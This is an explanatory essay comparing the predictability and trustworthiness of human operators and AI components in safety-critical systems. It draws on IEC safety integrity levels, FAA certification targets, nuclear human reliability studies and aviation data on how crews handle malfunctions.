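# Predictability and trust of humans compared with AI in safety-critical systems

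## What predictability, reliability and trust mean in safety engineering

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or do other grave damage. Aircraft, power plants, chemical works, hospitals and cars all contain such systems. Engineers call the trained people who run or supervise them operators, whether they are pilots, control-room workers, clinicians or drivers. Some of an operator's tasks can now be given to an AI component, which is a part of the larger system that developers trained on data rather than programmed with explicit rules. Anyone choosing between the two wants to know which is more predictable and how much trust each has earned. Safety engineers had to decide how far to rely on relays, software and people long before AI, and they have fairly exact terms for making these judgements.

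When the level in a storage tank at a chemical plant rises too far, an alarm sounds, and somebody has to work out whether the reading is real and close the inlet valve before the tank overflows. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance on such tasks from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), counts the operator's response as one part of the safety function, alongside the sensor, the alarm and the valve. A fixed rule could shut the valve at a set level without a person or an AI. Judgement is needed when the gauge may be faulty, or when a sudden closure would cause trouble elsewhere in the plant, and an AI component could in principle replace the operator in those cases. It is less obvious what "more predictable" would mean for the operator or the AI.

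### Four senses of predictability

One meaning is consistency, or doing the same thing when the same situation recurs. An operator who closes the valve promptly on Monday may hesitate over the same reading at the end of a night shift. Much software always gives the same output for the same input, though programs built on language models often do not.

Calling a component predictable can also mean that its failure rate is known. If a plant's records show, over enough alarms, that one in a hundred is missed, safety engineers can plan around that figure without knowing which alarm will be missed next. It can also mean that the component fails in known kinds of situation, which engineers can describe and write down. The remaining sense is foreseeability, or how well an observer can tell in advance where the failure will come. A supervisor may see that a colleague is exhausted and step in without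 a written rule. But the person on shift may not foresee a machine's failure, even if the manual lists its weak spot, because they have never opened the manual.

Components can be equally reliable but not equally predictable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three AI components each face 10,000 alarms and each fail on 100 of them. The ship-blind component fails whenever a tanker ship is unloading into the tank, which is the case for 1% of alarms. The erratic component fails at random, with a 1% chance on each alarm. The quirky component always fails on the same 100 odd combinations of readings, which nobody has been able to describe.

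All three components have the same known failure rate. If each alarm is replayed ten times, the ship-blind and quirky components repeat their results exactly, while the erratic one fails at least once on roughly 956 of the 10,000 alarms. Suppose an observer then has to pick out beforehand the 100 alarms most likely to go wrong. An observer who knows about the ships will catch all 100 of the ship-blind component's failures, but guessing catches only about one failure of either of the other components. The quirky component is therefore consistent and has a known failure rate, yet its failures are impossible to foresee. A known failure rate can also change with operating conditions. If the port gets busier and ships are unloading during 2% of alarms, the ship-blind component's failure rate doubles, although nothing inside it has changed.

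### What an engineer can do about each kind of failure

The difference between the ship-blind component and the erratic one matters most in practice. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. They point out that two agents can have the same accuracy score even if one fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks and the other fails unpredictably. They add that people can divide work between themselves and the agent only in the first case.

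For the component that fails when a ship is unloading, the engineer adds a rule that sends alarms to a person during unloading. The component then handles 9,900 alarms without a failure, and the operator handles the other 100. HSE says that analysts typically assume an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action one time in ten, or one time in a hundred at best. At those rates, the 100 failures would fall to ten, or to one at best. The rule works only if the plant can recognise the condition in time, which is easy for a ship but may be hard for other conditions.

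No such rule exists for the erratic component, because nothing marks out the bad cases. A person could check every alarm, but would have to look at 10,000 of them to get the benefit that the ship rule delivers with 100. The better remedy is redundancy. If two components fail independently, each on 1% of alarms, and either one can close the valve, both will miss about one alarm in 10,000. (The price is more needless closures, since either can also act by mistake.)

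Redundancy does not help the ship-blind component, because a second copy fails on the same ships. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for makers of large aeroplanes, includes in its definition of a "single failure" any set of failures that the maker cannot show to be independent. If two copies have the same blind spot, their shared failure therefore counts as one. Rabanser and colleagues hold that a system failing in known, expected ways is often preferable to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. That is right when someone can route the known cases elsewhere. If nobody can, and a truly independent backup is available, random failures are easier to manage.

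### Reliability, safety and trust

Reliability is the probability of doing the required task correctly under stated conditions. The conditions are part of the claim because reliability measured when a port has few ships is weak evidence of reliability in a year when it has many.

*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a text for engineering students in Norway, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. The definition comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes technical standards. Risk combines what can go wrong, how likely it is and how bad the outcome would be. The word "unacceptable" implies that the risk never reaches zero and that an authority, a company or society has to decide how much is tolerable.

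A part can be unreliable but still safe. For example, a valve that springs shut at every power cut will keep interrupting production but will not overflow the tank. A part can also be reliable but dangerous if it meets a specification that left something out. Dobbe (2022) describes such a case in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*. On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S driving on the company's "Autopilot" feature failed to brake for a tractor-trailer crossing the highway near Williston, Florida, and the driver, Joshua Brown, died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found no broken part that explained the failure. The control system could not identify a truck crossing the car's path because Tesla had not designed it to.

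The investigators also found that the design let the driver rely too heavily on the automation, since it allowed long periods of disengagement from driving. Trustworthiness is how far something deserves reliance, and trust is how far people are willing to rely on it. At Williston, trust exceeded trustworthiness. Trust can also fall short, as when an operator who has heard too many false alarms ignores a true one. Engineers want calibrated trust, which rises and falls with actual trustworthiness, case by case. Calibration is possible when failures are foreseeable. An operator can rely fully on the ship-blind component until a ship comes in, and then not at all, but can only hold the same middling level of trust in the erratic component all the time.

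Regulators also place trust in people, but on differing terms. HSE assumes that an operator fails once in every ten demands, whereas the FAA considers it infeasible at present to assign probabilities to errors by flight crews and maintenance staff. Instead, an aircraft maker consults pilots and human-factors specialists, and sometimes runs simulator tests. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the maker may then assume that the crew will take the corrective action satisfactorily. The same competent person could therefore be treated as 90% reliable in one calculation and as, in effect, certain to act correctly in the other, without either figure being based on a measurement of that person.

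### Per demand, per hour, per mile

Engineers choose a measure of failure that suits how a device is used. For a device that acts only in an emergency, they use the probability of failure on demand, which is the fraction of times it fails when needed. For a device that works all the time, they use the rate of dangerous failures per hour. Under the IEC's scheme, as Lundteigen explains it, a safety function is in "low-demand" mode if it is needed less than once a year on average, in "high-demand" mode if it is needed once a year or more, and in "continuous" mode if it runs as part of normal operation. Road safety engineers also measure failures per mile.

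Turning a per-demand figure into a rate takes one more number, the frequency of demands:

rate of accidents let through = demands per year × probability of failure on demand

Lundteigen gives the example of a safety function that fails on one in 200 demands (0.005). It lets through one hazardous event in 200 years if there is one demand a year, and one in 2,000 years if there is one demand a decade.

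Ignoring this step produces absurd comparisons, and HSE happens to print the raw material for one in a single table: operator action, typically one failure in ten demands, and a high-integrity protective system, no better than one dangerous failure in a billion hours. Read carelessly, 10⁻¹ against 10⁻⁹ makes the machine a hundred million times better than the person. Suppose, though, that the operator faces one emergency a year. Failing at one in ten means one uncontrolled event in ten years, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the ratio drops to about 11,000. With one emergency a century it is about 114. The operator has not changed at all between these figures. (They also set a typical person beside the best machine anyone is allowed to claim.)

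Rates per mile and per hour don't convert directly either, because the conversion depends on speed. One crash per million miles is one in about 33,000 hours at 30 miles an hour, and one in half that time at 60. The International Federation of Airworthiness notes that people in aviation quote accidents per million flights, per million departures or per million flight hours. The choice can decide whether a part meets a safety requirement. The FAA usually divides the probability of a failure on a typical flight by the flight's length in hours. If a fault can occur only on landing, with a chance of one in a hundred million each time, its rate is 10⁻⁸ per flight hour on one-hour flights and 10⁻⁹ on ten-hour flights, even though the risk per landing is the same.

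### The targets set for machines

The general standard for electronic safety functions is IEC 61508, whose current edition is IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). It grew out of an earlier debate about whether to trust software with safety. Lundteigen recounts that before the 1980s, plants ran their safety logic on simple electromechanical relays. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers doubted that they should be used for safety, because software was less transparent, harder to verify and could contain a fault that went unnoticed for years until a particular condition triggered it. People now raise much the same objections to AI.

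The standard's answer was to sort safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a band of permitted failure. Lundteigen reproduces the bands:

| Level | Low demand: probability of failure per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
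| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

A SIL 1 function fails between once in 10 demands and once in 100, and a SIL 4 function between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000. Rabanser and colleagues give SIL 4 as anything below 10⁻⁵, but that figure is the bottom of the band. By HSE's figures, an operator typically fails one time in 10, which is the lenient limit of SIL 1, and at best one time in 100, which is the strict limit. The IEC does not allow anyone to claim a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single electronic system, because it considers these the limits of what relatively complex systems can achieve. Some industries will not use SIL 4 because they think it is unrealistic, according to Lundteigen, while railway signalling depends on it.

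Engineers can measure the rates at which parts wear out, but these numbers don't cover what the IEC calls systematic failures, which result from mistakes in specification or design. The IEC concedes that nobody can in general quantify the probability of such failures, so it prescribes how engineers must develop and check the system, and lets them claim the target once they have met every requirement. When an AI component misreads a gauge, the fault usually lies in its training or design, so the numbers don't cover it. The draft third edition of the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) keeps both limits and brings some classes of AI software within the standard's scope, one of them only with additional requirements from a separate document. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected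 publication date.

Aviation has the most famous target. For a catastrophic failure condition, one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, the FAA looks for an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. A billion hours is about 114,000 years. The figure dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials put the chance of a severe accident at about one in a million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of such accidents, so they allowed all systems together one in ten million. It was impractical to check that total by going through every hazard, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance by a hundred, which gave one in a billion for each.

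The one-in-a-billion figure is therefore a share of a budget, and the FAA warns against reading it as a goal for accident rates. Meeting it is also not enough. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable, and a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ does not help if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The IEC treats 10⁻⁹ as the lowest failure rate that anyone may claim for one electronic system, whereas the FAA treats it as the highest probability allowed for a catastrophic failure condition. Aircraft makers get below it by designing aircraft so that a catastrophe requires several independent failures together.

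### Safety as a property of the whole system

Dobbe builds on the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, who holds that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. She considers safety an emergent property, which arises from how the parts, the people and the organisations around them interact. She also doubts that probabilities are the best way to understand risk. The standards bodies' views are closer to hers than their tables suggest. The FAA wants its numbers to supplement engineering judgement, not replace it, and the IEC says that a safety strategy must consider all the protective systems together, including any people who are part of them.

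The tank shows why this matters for the choice between a person and an AI component. Suppose that the level rises dangerously once a year, the operator misses one such event in ten, and the automatic trip that backs up the operator fails on one demand in 200. If the two fail independently, the tank overflows about once in 2,000 years. Now suppose that an AI component that misses only one event in a hundred replaces the operator. If it also failed independently of the trip, the tank would overflow about once in 20,000 years. But if the AI component reads the same level gauge as the trip, and that gauge sticks on one demand in 500, both fail together and the tank overflows about once in 500 years. The plant is therefore about four times safer with the operator, who misses ten times as many events but can walk out and look at the tank. The choice between them depends on how much each adds to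 the existing protection, which can't be determined from its own failure rate alone.

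## How engineers estimate the chance of human error

HSE's figure of one failure in ten for an operator answering an alarm is a rule of thumb. Nuclear risk studies need estimates for particular tasks, and analysts produce them with a family of methods called human reliability analysis. Each estimate is a human error probability, the estimated chance that a person or crew fails at a defined task. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra count about fifty such methods worldwide in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The methods differ in detail, but an analyst typically defines the failure, splits the task into parts, rates the conditions under which it is done, gives each part a probability, allows for the chance that someone catches the mistake, and combines the results.

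### A worked example: feed-and-bleed

In a pressurised-water reactor, water heated by the core flows through steam generators, where it heats a separate supply of water called feedwater. The fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so if the plant loses all its feedwater, the steam generators boil dry and the core loses its normal cooling. The crew can then resort to feed-and-bleed, which means pumping water straight into the reactor's own cooling circuit and opening valves to let hot water and steam out.

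*SACADA and HuREX part 2* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2022) uses two databases of operators' performance in training simulators to estimate the chance that a crew makes an error. The NRC developed SACADA, and HuREX comes from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute.

Defining the failure means deciding when the task begins and when it is too late to complete it. One of the analyses using SACADA began with the reactor's shutdown. Two others began later, when a control-room display showed that the plant was losing its means of removing heat. An earlier start includes more steps at which the crew can make a mistake.

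The two analyses with the later start split the task into three parts. The shift technical advisor, who monitors the plant's safety functions during an emergency, has to notice that a branch on the display has turned from green to red and tell the supervisor. The supervisor has to open the right procedure, determine that nobody can restore the feedwater, and order feed-and-bleed. The reactor operator then has to stop the main coolant pumps and carry out feed-and-bleed.

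The analyst then identifies the performance-shaping factors, the conditions that raise or lower the chance of error. Each factor in SACADA has a few settings. For workload, they are normal, concurrent demands, and multiple concurrent demands. The method assumes that different tasks of the same mental type have similar error rates under the same conditions, so an analyst can use records of other monitoring tasks to estimate how often an advisor misses the red branch. Some borrowing of data is unavoidable because the settings can combine in 60,000 to 3 million ways, depending on the type of task, and the database held about 18,000 observations.

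Y. James Chang of the NRC looked for observations made under the same or similar conditions and divided failures by attempts. Crews had failed at 2 of 155 monitoring tasks, 4 of 1,169 decisions and 1 of 420 actions. Feed-and-bleed succeeds only if every part succeeds, so the chance of failure is one minus the product of the chances of success:

1 − Π(1 − p) = 1 − (1 − 2/155) × (1 − 4/1,169) × (1 − 1/420) ≈ 0.019

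The estimate is about one failure in 54 attempts. It is based on seven observed failures, and the formula treats the parts as independent. One more failure among the 155 monitoring tasks would have raised the estimate to 0.025, or one in 40.

### Three answers from one database

Two other groups analysed SACADA data for the same emergency. Nelson and colleagues arrived at 0.061, and Azarm and colleagues at 0.039.

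Nelson's group used the same three parts as Chang but counted only observations whose conditions matched exactly, while Chang also included some with a lighter workload or more time. Nelson's group started with a guess of 0.001 for every combination of conditions and updated it with the data. They gave the guess so little weight that it hardly affected the estimates where data existed.

| Part of the task | Chang | Nelson and colleagues |
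|---|---|---|
| Noticing the red branch | 0.013 | 0.0033 |
| Deciding on feed-and-bleed | 0.0034 | 0.053 |
| Carrying it out | 0.0024 | 0.0050 |
| Whole task | 0.019 | 0.061 |

Chang's and Nelson's totals differ by a factor of about three, but their figures for the individual parts differ more. Nelson's figure for the decision is about fifteen times Chang's, while the figure for noticing the display is only a quarter of Chang's. A plant manager who wanted to reduce the risk would therefore focus on the advisor watching the display if using Chang's numbers, but on the supervisor if using Nelson's.

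Only Azarm's group started from the reactor's shutdown. They counted eleven parts and used a statistical test to decide which conditions were similar enough to pool. All three approaches are defensible. When crews fail this rarely, the analyst has to choose between a few observations that match closely and many that match less closely, and the estimate depends on that choice.

### Smaller steps, and credit for recovery

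Plant staff enter the SACADA records during training. For HuREX, specialists study videos and simulator logs afterwards and divide the operators' work into much smaller steps, as small as reading one value or passing on one order. The HuREX table for the APR1400, a Korean reactor with a fully digital control room, has 45,000 rows.

An information-gathering step, such as checking whether a valve is open, has an error probability of 0.00043, or about one in 2,300. When an urgent extra task comes up, as happens early in an emergency, the probability is about 4.5 times as high, or roughly one in 520. Other steps are much more prone to error. On the APR1400, somebody has to switch on power to the valves at a cabinet outside the control room. Kim and colleagues estimate the probability of an error in communicating with people outside at 0.012, 28 times the figure for gathering information in calm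 conditions.

Adding up the critical steps gave 0.0779, after an allowance for crew members catching their own and each other's mistakes. Analysts call such an allowance recovery credit. The HuREX method recognises six other sources of it:

- a later step in the procedure that reviews the diagnosis
- an unmistakable sign, such as the control-room lights going out
- a new shift taking over
- a full recheck once the plant is stable
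- monitoring by the technical advisor
- a step in the procedure that verifies the result

The crew had only about 20 minutes, too little time for the new shift, the recheck or the advisor to catch the error, and nothing as obvious as a blackout would alert them. The procedure included a step for checking the result, and under the method such a step has a 50% chance of catching the error. The final estimate was therefore 0.0779 × 0.5 = 0.0389.

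The simulator data don't support that last halving, because they covered recovery only through crew members' own checks. Kim and colleagues took the remaining values from an older rule about how one error affects the next. The result also doesn't confirm Azarm's 0.039, because the two analyses concern different reactors, control rooms and actions.

How often crews correct their errors depends heavily on the kind of error. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) lists the counts for the HuREX crews. In digital control rooms, crews corrected 15 of 27 errors in gathering information, 40 of 146 in planning and giving instructions, and 10 of 77 in carrying out actions. In older control rooms with conventional panels, they corrected 9 of 20 errors in carrying out actions. Park and colleagues suggest that the extra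 work of navigating the screens may explain the difference. These counts cover the crews' own checks, not the verifying step that Kim's group credited.

Park and colleagues also studied automation as a performance-shaping factor. Participants started up a reactor in a simplified simulator, using either automatic or manual controls. Students made more errors on the automated tasks, and many of them stopped watching the core temperature while the automatic control raised the reactor's power. The effect was not statistically significant among licensed operators, and the correlation was very weak even among students.

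### Predictions compared with real crews

In the NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study*, organisations from ten countries checked human reliability analysis against the behaviour of real crews. Fourteen crews of licensed operators handled emergencies in a full-scope simulator at Halden, Norway. The emergencies were a loss of feedwater and a burst steam generator tube, each in a basic and a complicated version. Thirteen teams of analysts, using the same information pack, estimated how likely the crews were to fail at each task. The researchers who scored the crews did not know these estimates.

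One of the tasks was to start feed-and-bleed before the steam generators ran dry. Simulator problems left ten crews' runs to analyse. In the basic version, all ten crews met the deadline. In the complicated version, the level gauges on two of the three steam generators gave false high readings. Crews were supposed to start when two levels fell below 12%, but the faulty gauges would never read that low, and seven of the ten crews missed the deadline.

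Two of the three successful crews had accidentally raised the pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit, which met a different criterion in the procedure for starting feed-and-bleed. The third was the only crew to work out that the gauges were wrong, and the expert raters still marked it down for waiting too long afterwards. All seven late crews started feed-and-bleed before the core would have been damaged. A simple count of seven failures and three successes would not show that two of the successes were accidental or that every failure was recoverable.

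Even without the highest and lowest estimates for each task, the analysts' predictions typically spanned a factor of a hundred for the burst-tube tasks and about ten for the loss of feedwater. No method was consistently cautious or optimistic, so a user could not correct the results by scaling them up or down.

Many teams of analysts also underestimated the chance of failure on the hardest tasks. In one task, crews had five minutes after closing a relief valve to notice that it was leaking. All seven crews who faced it failed, though one team of analysts had put the chance of failure at 0.025. That team had assumed that crews had nothing left to diagnose once they reached the right procedure, but crews have to keep interpreting the plant's condition while they follow a procedure.

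Forester, Dang and colleagues found in *Conclusions on Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods* that several methods let analysts make this assumption. In SPAR-H, a widely used method, the starting probability of error for carrying out an action is a tenth of that for a diagnosis, so an analyst can change the estimate tenfold just by choosing the category.

Teams also picked different performance-shaping factors for the same situation and weighted them differently, and the methods gave them little guidance. Some methods instead ask the analyst to describe how a crew might come to fail. Forester and colleagues found that these methods gave a fuller account of the difficulties but did not reliably produce better probabilities. Some analyses produced reasonable probabilities without identifying all the factors that had affected the crews. Such probabilities might be adequate for a risk study,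 but they would be little help in deciding what to fix.

At Halden, only one team used each method, with one exception, so the researchers could not cleanly separate the method's effect from the team's. A later study assigned two teams to each of four methods and a ninth team to a hybrid. Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014), in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*, compared the teams' predictions with the performance of four crews on an American plant's training simulator. The teams could visit the plant, watch a crew train and interview the instructors. On most tasks, the estimates from teams using the same method were within about a factor of ten of each other.

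Much of the remaining difference came from decisions that the methods left open, such as how to divide the task or how long an action would take. Some analysts gave no credit for recovery simply because they preferred a cautious result. Many teams again underestimated the chance of failure on the hardest task, which all four crews failed. Every team ranked the same task as easiest, but they disagreed about how likely crews were to fail it. Liao and colleagues read this as a lack of consensus about how often people err when conditions are good. Anyone comparing operators with a machine on routine work would need to know that rate.

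### What the estimates can predict

Human reliability analysis is better at ranking tasks than at giving exact probabilities. In the American study, most methods put the tasks in roughly the right order of difficulty. At Halden, the predicted error probabilities, taken together, fell as the burst-tube tasks got easier, but only across the four hardest. They did not clearly differ among the other five.

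Simulator trials can't establish small error probabilities either. The NRC study calculated that with no failures in ten runs, the true failure rate could be between 0.0002 and 0.17, at 90% confidence. Seven failures in ten runs narrow the rate to within a factor of about two. Trials of this size can therefore show that an estimate for a hard task is much too low, but they can't confirm that crews fail at an easy task only once in a thousand attempts.

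The estimates also give little information about any particular crew. The Halden crews used the same emergency procedures but differed in the routes they took through them and in how they divided tasks and passed on information. Most methods leave out this variation and model a typical well-trained crew. The NRC's standard risk models are even less specific for at least one operator action. The NRC says they use a single industry average of 0.02 for it at every pressurised-water reactor, in nearly all scenarios.

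Kim and colleagues note that ordinary simulator training doesn't cover large earthquakes, control-room fires or much of the work done elsewhere in the plant, so analysts have no data from it for these conditions and must rely on expert judgement and published research. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that many older methods had no strong basis in data, and that the uncertainty was sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of regulatory decisions. To address this, they collected error data from simulators, plant operations, laboratory experiments and other industries into 27 tables. The NRC released its database report, *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System*, in January 2025. Its new family of methods was still developing a few months earlier, when Chang (2024) described the tools for qualitative assessment as mature and said current work focused on estimating probabilities.

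### The rule for operators who answer alarms

Chemical plants and other process industries face the same uncertainty when a company relies on an operator to respond to an alarm. HSE sets stricter requirements when the company claims a larger reduction in risk. If the company claims that the alarm and the response together reduce a risk by a factor of up to 10, HSE treats the arrangement as low-integrity. If it claims more, the arrangement counts as a safety instrumented system and must meet BS EN 61511, the process industry's standard for such systems. The standard allows a person to be part of the system. In both cases HSE expects more documentation, training, maintenance and testing than for an ordinary alarm.

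The claim covers the equipment as well as the operator. Suppose the equipment fails once in 100 demands and the operator once in ten. The arrangement then fails with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.109, so it reduces the risk about ninefold. Better equipment cannot raise the factor above 10, because the operator still fails one time in ten. If the operator fails only one time in 100, which is HSE's best case, the same equipment gives a factor of about 50, and the company has to meet the standard.

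HSE's guidance does not set a probability of operator error. HEART, one of the techniques for estimating human error tested at Halden, lists more than 30 conditions that make errors more likely. Each has a maximum multiplier, and the analyst judges how much of it to apply. Forester and colleagues found that the method offered little guidance on how to do this. According to HSE's guidance, methods such as HEART need expert application and are open to user error. The difference between a ninefold and a fiftyfold reduction in the example comes entirely from a tenfold change in the operator's error probability. In the American study, estimates from two teams using the same method could also differ by a factor of about ten.

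## How human variability causes accidents and prevents them

In simulator studies, the estimated chance that a trained operator fails at a single task is often near one in a hundred or one in a thousand. Yet Americans drive about 100 million miles for each road death, and before the pandemic airlines flew around 40 million flights a year with a handful of fatal crashes. In *Humans are very reliable agents*, Alyssa Vance (2022) used these driving and flight figures to argue that people almost never make a fatal mistake. Her conclusion is not easy to reconcile with the simulator error rates.

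### One fatal error in ten billion decisions

Vance assumed that a driver makes 100 decisions per mile:

100 million miles per death × 100 decisions per mile = 10 billion decisions per death

A driver therefore makes one fatal error in ten billion decisions. The same method, assuming 100 chances to crash per flight, gives pilots a rate of about one in a billion. Vance compared drivers with models from Redwood Research, an AI safety group whose language models failed about three times in 100,000, and judged drivers to be around five orders of magnitude better.

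The figure of 100 decisions per mile is a guess, and the estimate for drivers changes in proportion to it. A bigger problem is that this estimate counts only errors that kill, while the figure for the models counts every failure. If drivers got one decision in 1,000 wrong, much like operators in a simulator, they would make a mistake every ten miles, or ten million mistakes for each death. That error rate is consistent with the actual death rate if only one mistake in ten million is fatal.

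Readers who replied to Vance suggested why so few mistakes kill. One pointed out that drivers can put most wrong decisions right with the next one. A driver who drifts out of a lane usually has a moment to notice and steer back. Nuclear simulators offer some support for this. Massaiu (2014), in *Extracting Human Reliability Information from Data Collected at Different Simulators*, recounts that in studies from the 1980s, crews corrected most errors on small tasks when they had enough time. In other studies from that decade, crews had 1,600 opportunities to go significantly wrong and never did. (Zero failures in 1,600 attempts is still compatible with a true rate of about one in 530, at 95% confidence.)

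Other replies credited the engineers who design roads and cars around human mistakes. One reader described tests, without naming them, in which people steered more precisely with a joystick than with a wheel but crashed more, because the joystick made it easier to give an extreme input by accident. Another noted that surgery became much less deadly through better tools, procedures and training, so its low death rate isn't due to surgeons alone. Somebody answered that this doesn't affect the choice between a person and an AI, because a surgeon who can use those tools and procedures is still more reliable than an AI that can't.

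The average for human drivers also includes people who drive while drunk, exhausted or texting. A rested and attentive driver does much better, and one reader argued that self-driving cars should have to beat that driver. Another replied that the right comparison depends on who the car replaces. A robotaxi mostly replaces a taxi driver, who is probably sober, but if cheap robotaxis attract people who would otherwise have driven home drunk, they replace those drivers too.

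Vance's figure is best read as a measure of drivers together with their roads, their cars and their chances to recover from mistakes. An AI driver uses the same roads, but engineers designed them around the mistakes people make, and the AI may make different ones.

### How much trained people differ

Massaiu pooled three simulator experiments in which 23 crews of licensed operators from four nuclear plants followed similar emergency procedures. When a reactor loses its feedwater, the crew has to shut it down quickly so that the water in the steam generators lasts longer. In 29 simulated losses of feedwater, the fastest crews had about 90 minutes to start feed-and-bleed cooling before the core would be damaged. One crew took 51 seconds to shut the reactor down, which left it less than 30 minutes.

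The fourteen Halden crews, whose results are among those Massaiu pooled, also differed in how long they took to isolate the steam generator with the burst tube. In the complicated version, a steam pipe broke at the same time and the radiation readings that normally reveal a burst tube were missing.

| | Simple version | Complicated version |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 20 min | 25 min |
| Average time taken | 15 min 32 s | 26 min 54 s |
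| Slowest crew | 21 min 29 s | 45 min 27 s |

The gap between the average crew and the slowest grew from six minutes to more than 18. In *Individual Differences in Human Reliability Analysis*, Joe and Boring (2014) cite the same pattern of crews varying more as scenarios get more complex. They argue that analysts are wrong to treat these differences as random, because researchers have linked them to intelligence, emotional stability, group cohesion and communication habits. If so, a supervisor who knows a crew well could predict its performance more accurately than someone using an average error probability.

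Human performance can vary without anyone making an error. Ujita (2024), in *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, reports that response times in Japanese experiments differed about tenfold between crews, but that a slow response counts as correct if it falls within the time allowed.

The Halden analysts disagreed partly because they made different assumptions about timing, which Massaiu lists for the burst tube. One team thought crews in the simple version might wait up to 11 minutes before shutting down the reactor. The real crews took 2 minutes 23 seconds on average, and the slowest took six and a half minutes. For the complicated version, two teams used the same method, SPAR-H. One judged the time insufficient and put the probability of failure at 1, while the other rated the time as normal.

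Researchers have a harder time measuring how much one person varies from day to day. Recent practice seems to matter. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures, Malfunctions, and Systems Not Functioning as Expected* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) describes a 2005 experiment by Au on emergency steps that pilots must memorize. Au told 16 Boeing 737 pilots that the experiment was about new alerts, so they would not revise beforehand. The pilots had trouble identifying the failure and choosing the right procedure, even though they were sitting calmly in front of a poster of the flight deck. Airline pilots usually study these steps only before a proficiency check, every 6 or 12 months, so the check probably tests them near their best.

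Fatigue is another source of variation within one person. *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), covers crashes from 2005 to 2007. Where investigators traced the final failure to the driver, 7% of cases involved sleep or a similar lapse. According to NHTSA, police reports from 1989 to 1993 cited drowsiness or fatigue as a factor in 3.6% of fatal crashes. Neither share alone shows how much fatigue raises the risk of a crash, because we would also need to know how much driving people do while tired. If tired driving made up 1% of all driving, the 3.6% figure would mean a tired driver was about 3.7 times as likely as a rested one to have a fatal crash, but if it made up 3.6%, the two would be equally likely to have one.

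### Why things usually go right

Procedures for complex work never cover every condition, so people constantly adjust what they do to fit the situation. Most safety work treats this variation as something to remove, but the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel argues that these adjustments are a large part of why work usually goes well. Some of them also go wrong, and an investigator who looks only at accidents will see only those. Hollnagel calls the usual approach, which counts failures and tries to prevent them, Safety-I. To this he adds Safety-II, which studies how ordinary work succeeds. The NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) builds on his argument.

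Adjustment is common. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports, in which only 12.4% kept fully to the height and course of the published arrival route. They caution that the reasons are unclear, since some crews may have been avoiding storms. The figure also doesn't show that departing from the route made anyone safer, because if seven in eight flights depart from it, most flights that end in an accident probably do too.

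In 2013, PARC/CAST, a working group of US regulators and the aviation industry, examined what happens when something breaks, using data from trained observers who had sat in on 9,155 ordinary flights. Crews completed only one flight in ten as originally planned and entered into the flight computer. On 20% of flights, pilots had to deal with malfunctions that posed a threat.

The magazine of the US pilots' union used this figure for a thought experiment in ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024). From 2007 to 2016, the world's jets completed about 629,000 flights for each accident. Slides by Holbrook with the same thought experiment put the share of accidents involving human error at 70% to 80%. The higher share reproduces the union's result:

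629,000 ÷ 0.8 × 0.2 ≈ 157,000

By this count, pilots handle about 157,000 malfunctions for each accident to which human error contributes. Many of these malfunctions are minor, so handling one does not necessarily prevent an accident. Checklists cover most of the malfunctions, so a machine could in principle follow the same steps. Counting malfunctions alone, pilots prevent as many accidents as they contribute to if one malfunction in 157,000 would have ended in an accident without them. If the true share were one in 10,000, they would prevent about 16 accidents for each one they contributed to, and if it were one in a million, they would contribute to about six for each one they prevented.

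Nobody knows whether human variability causes more accidents than it prevents. Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, who tested crews in a Boeing 737 simulator, write that accident statistics list the crew as a causal factor in over 60% of fatal accidents to large transport aircraft, but that there are almost no data on how many accidents crews prevent.

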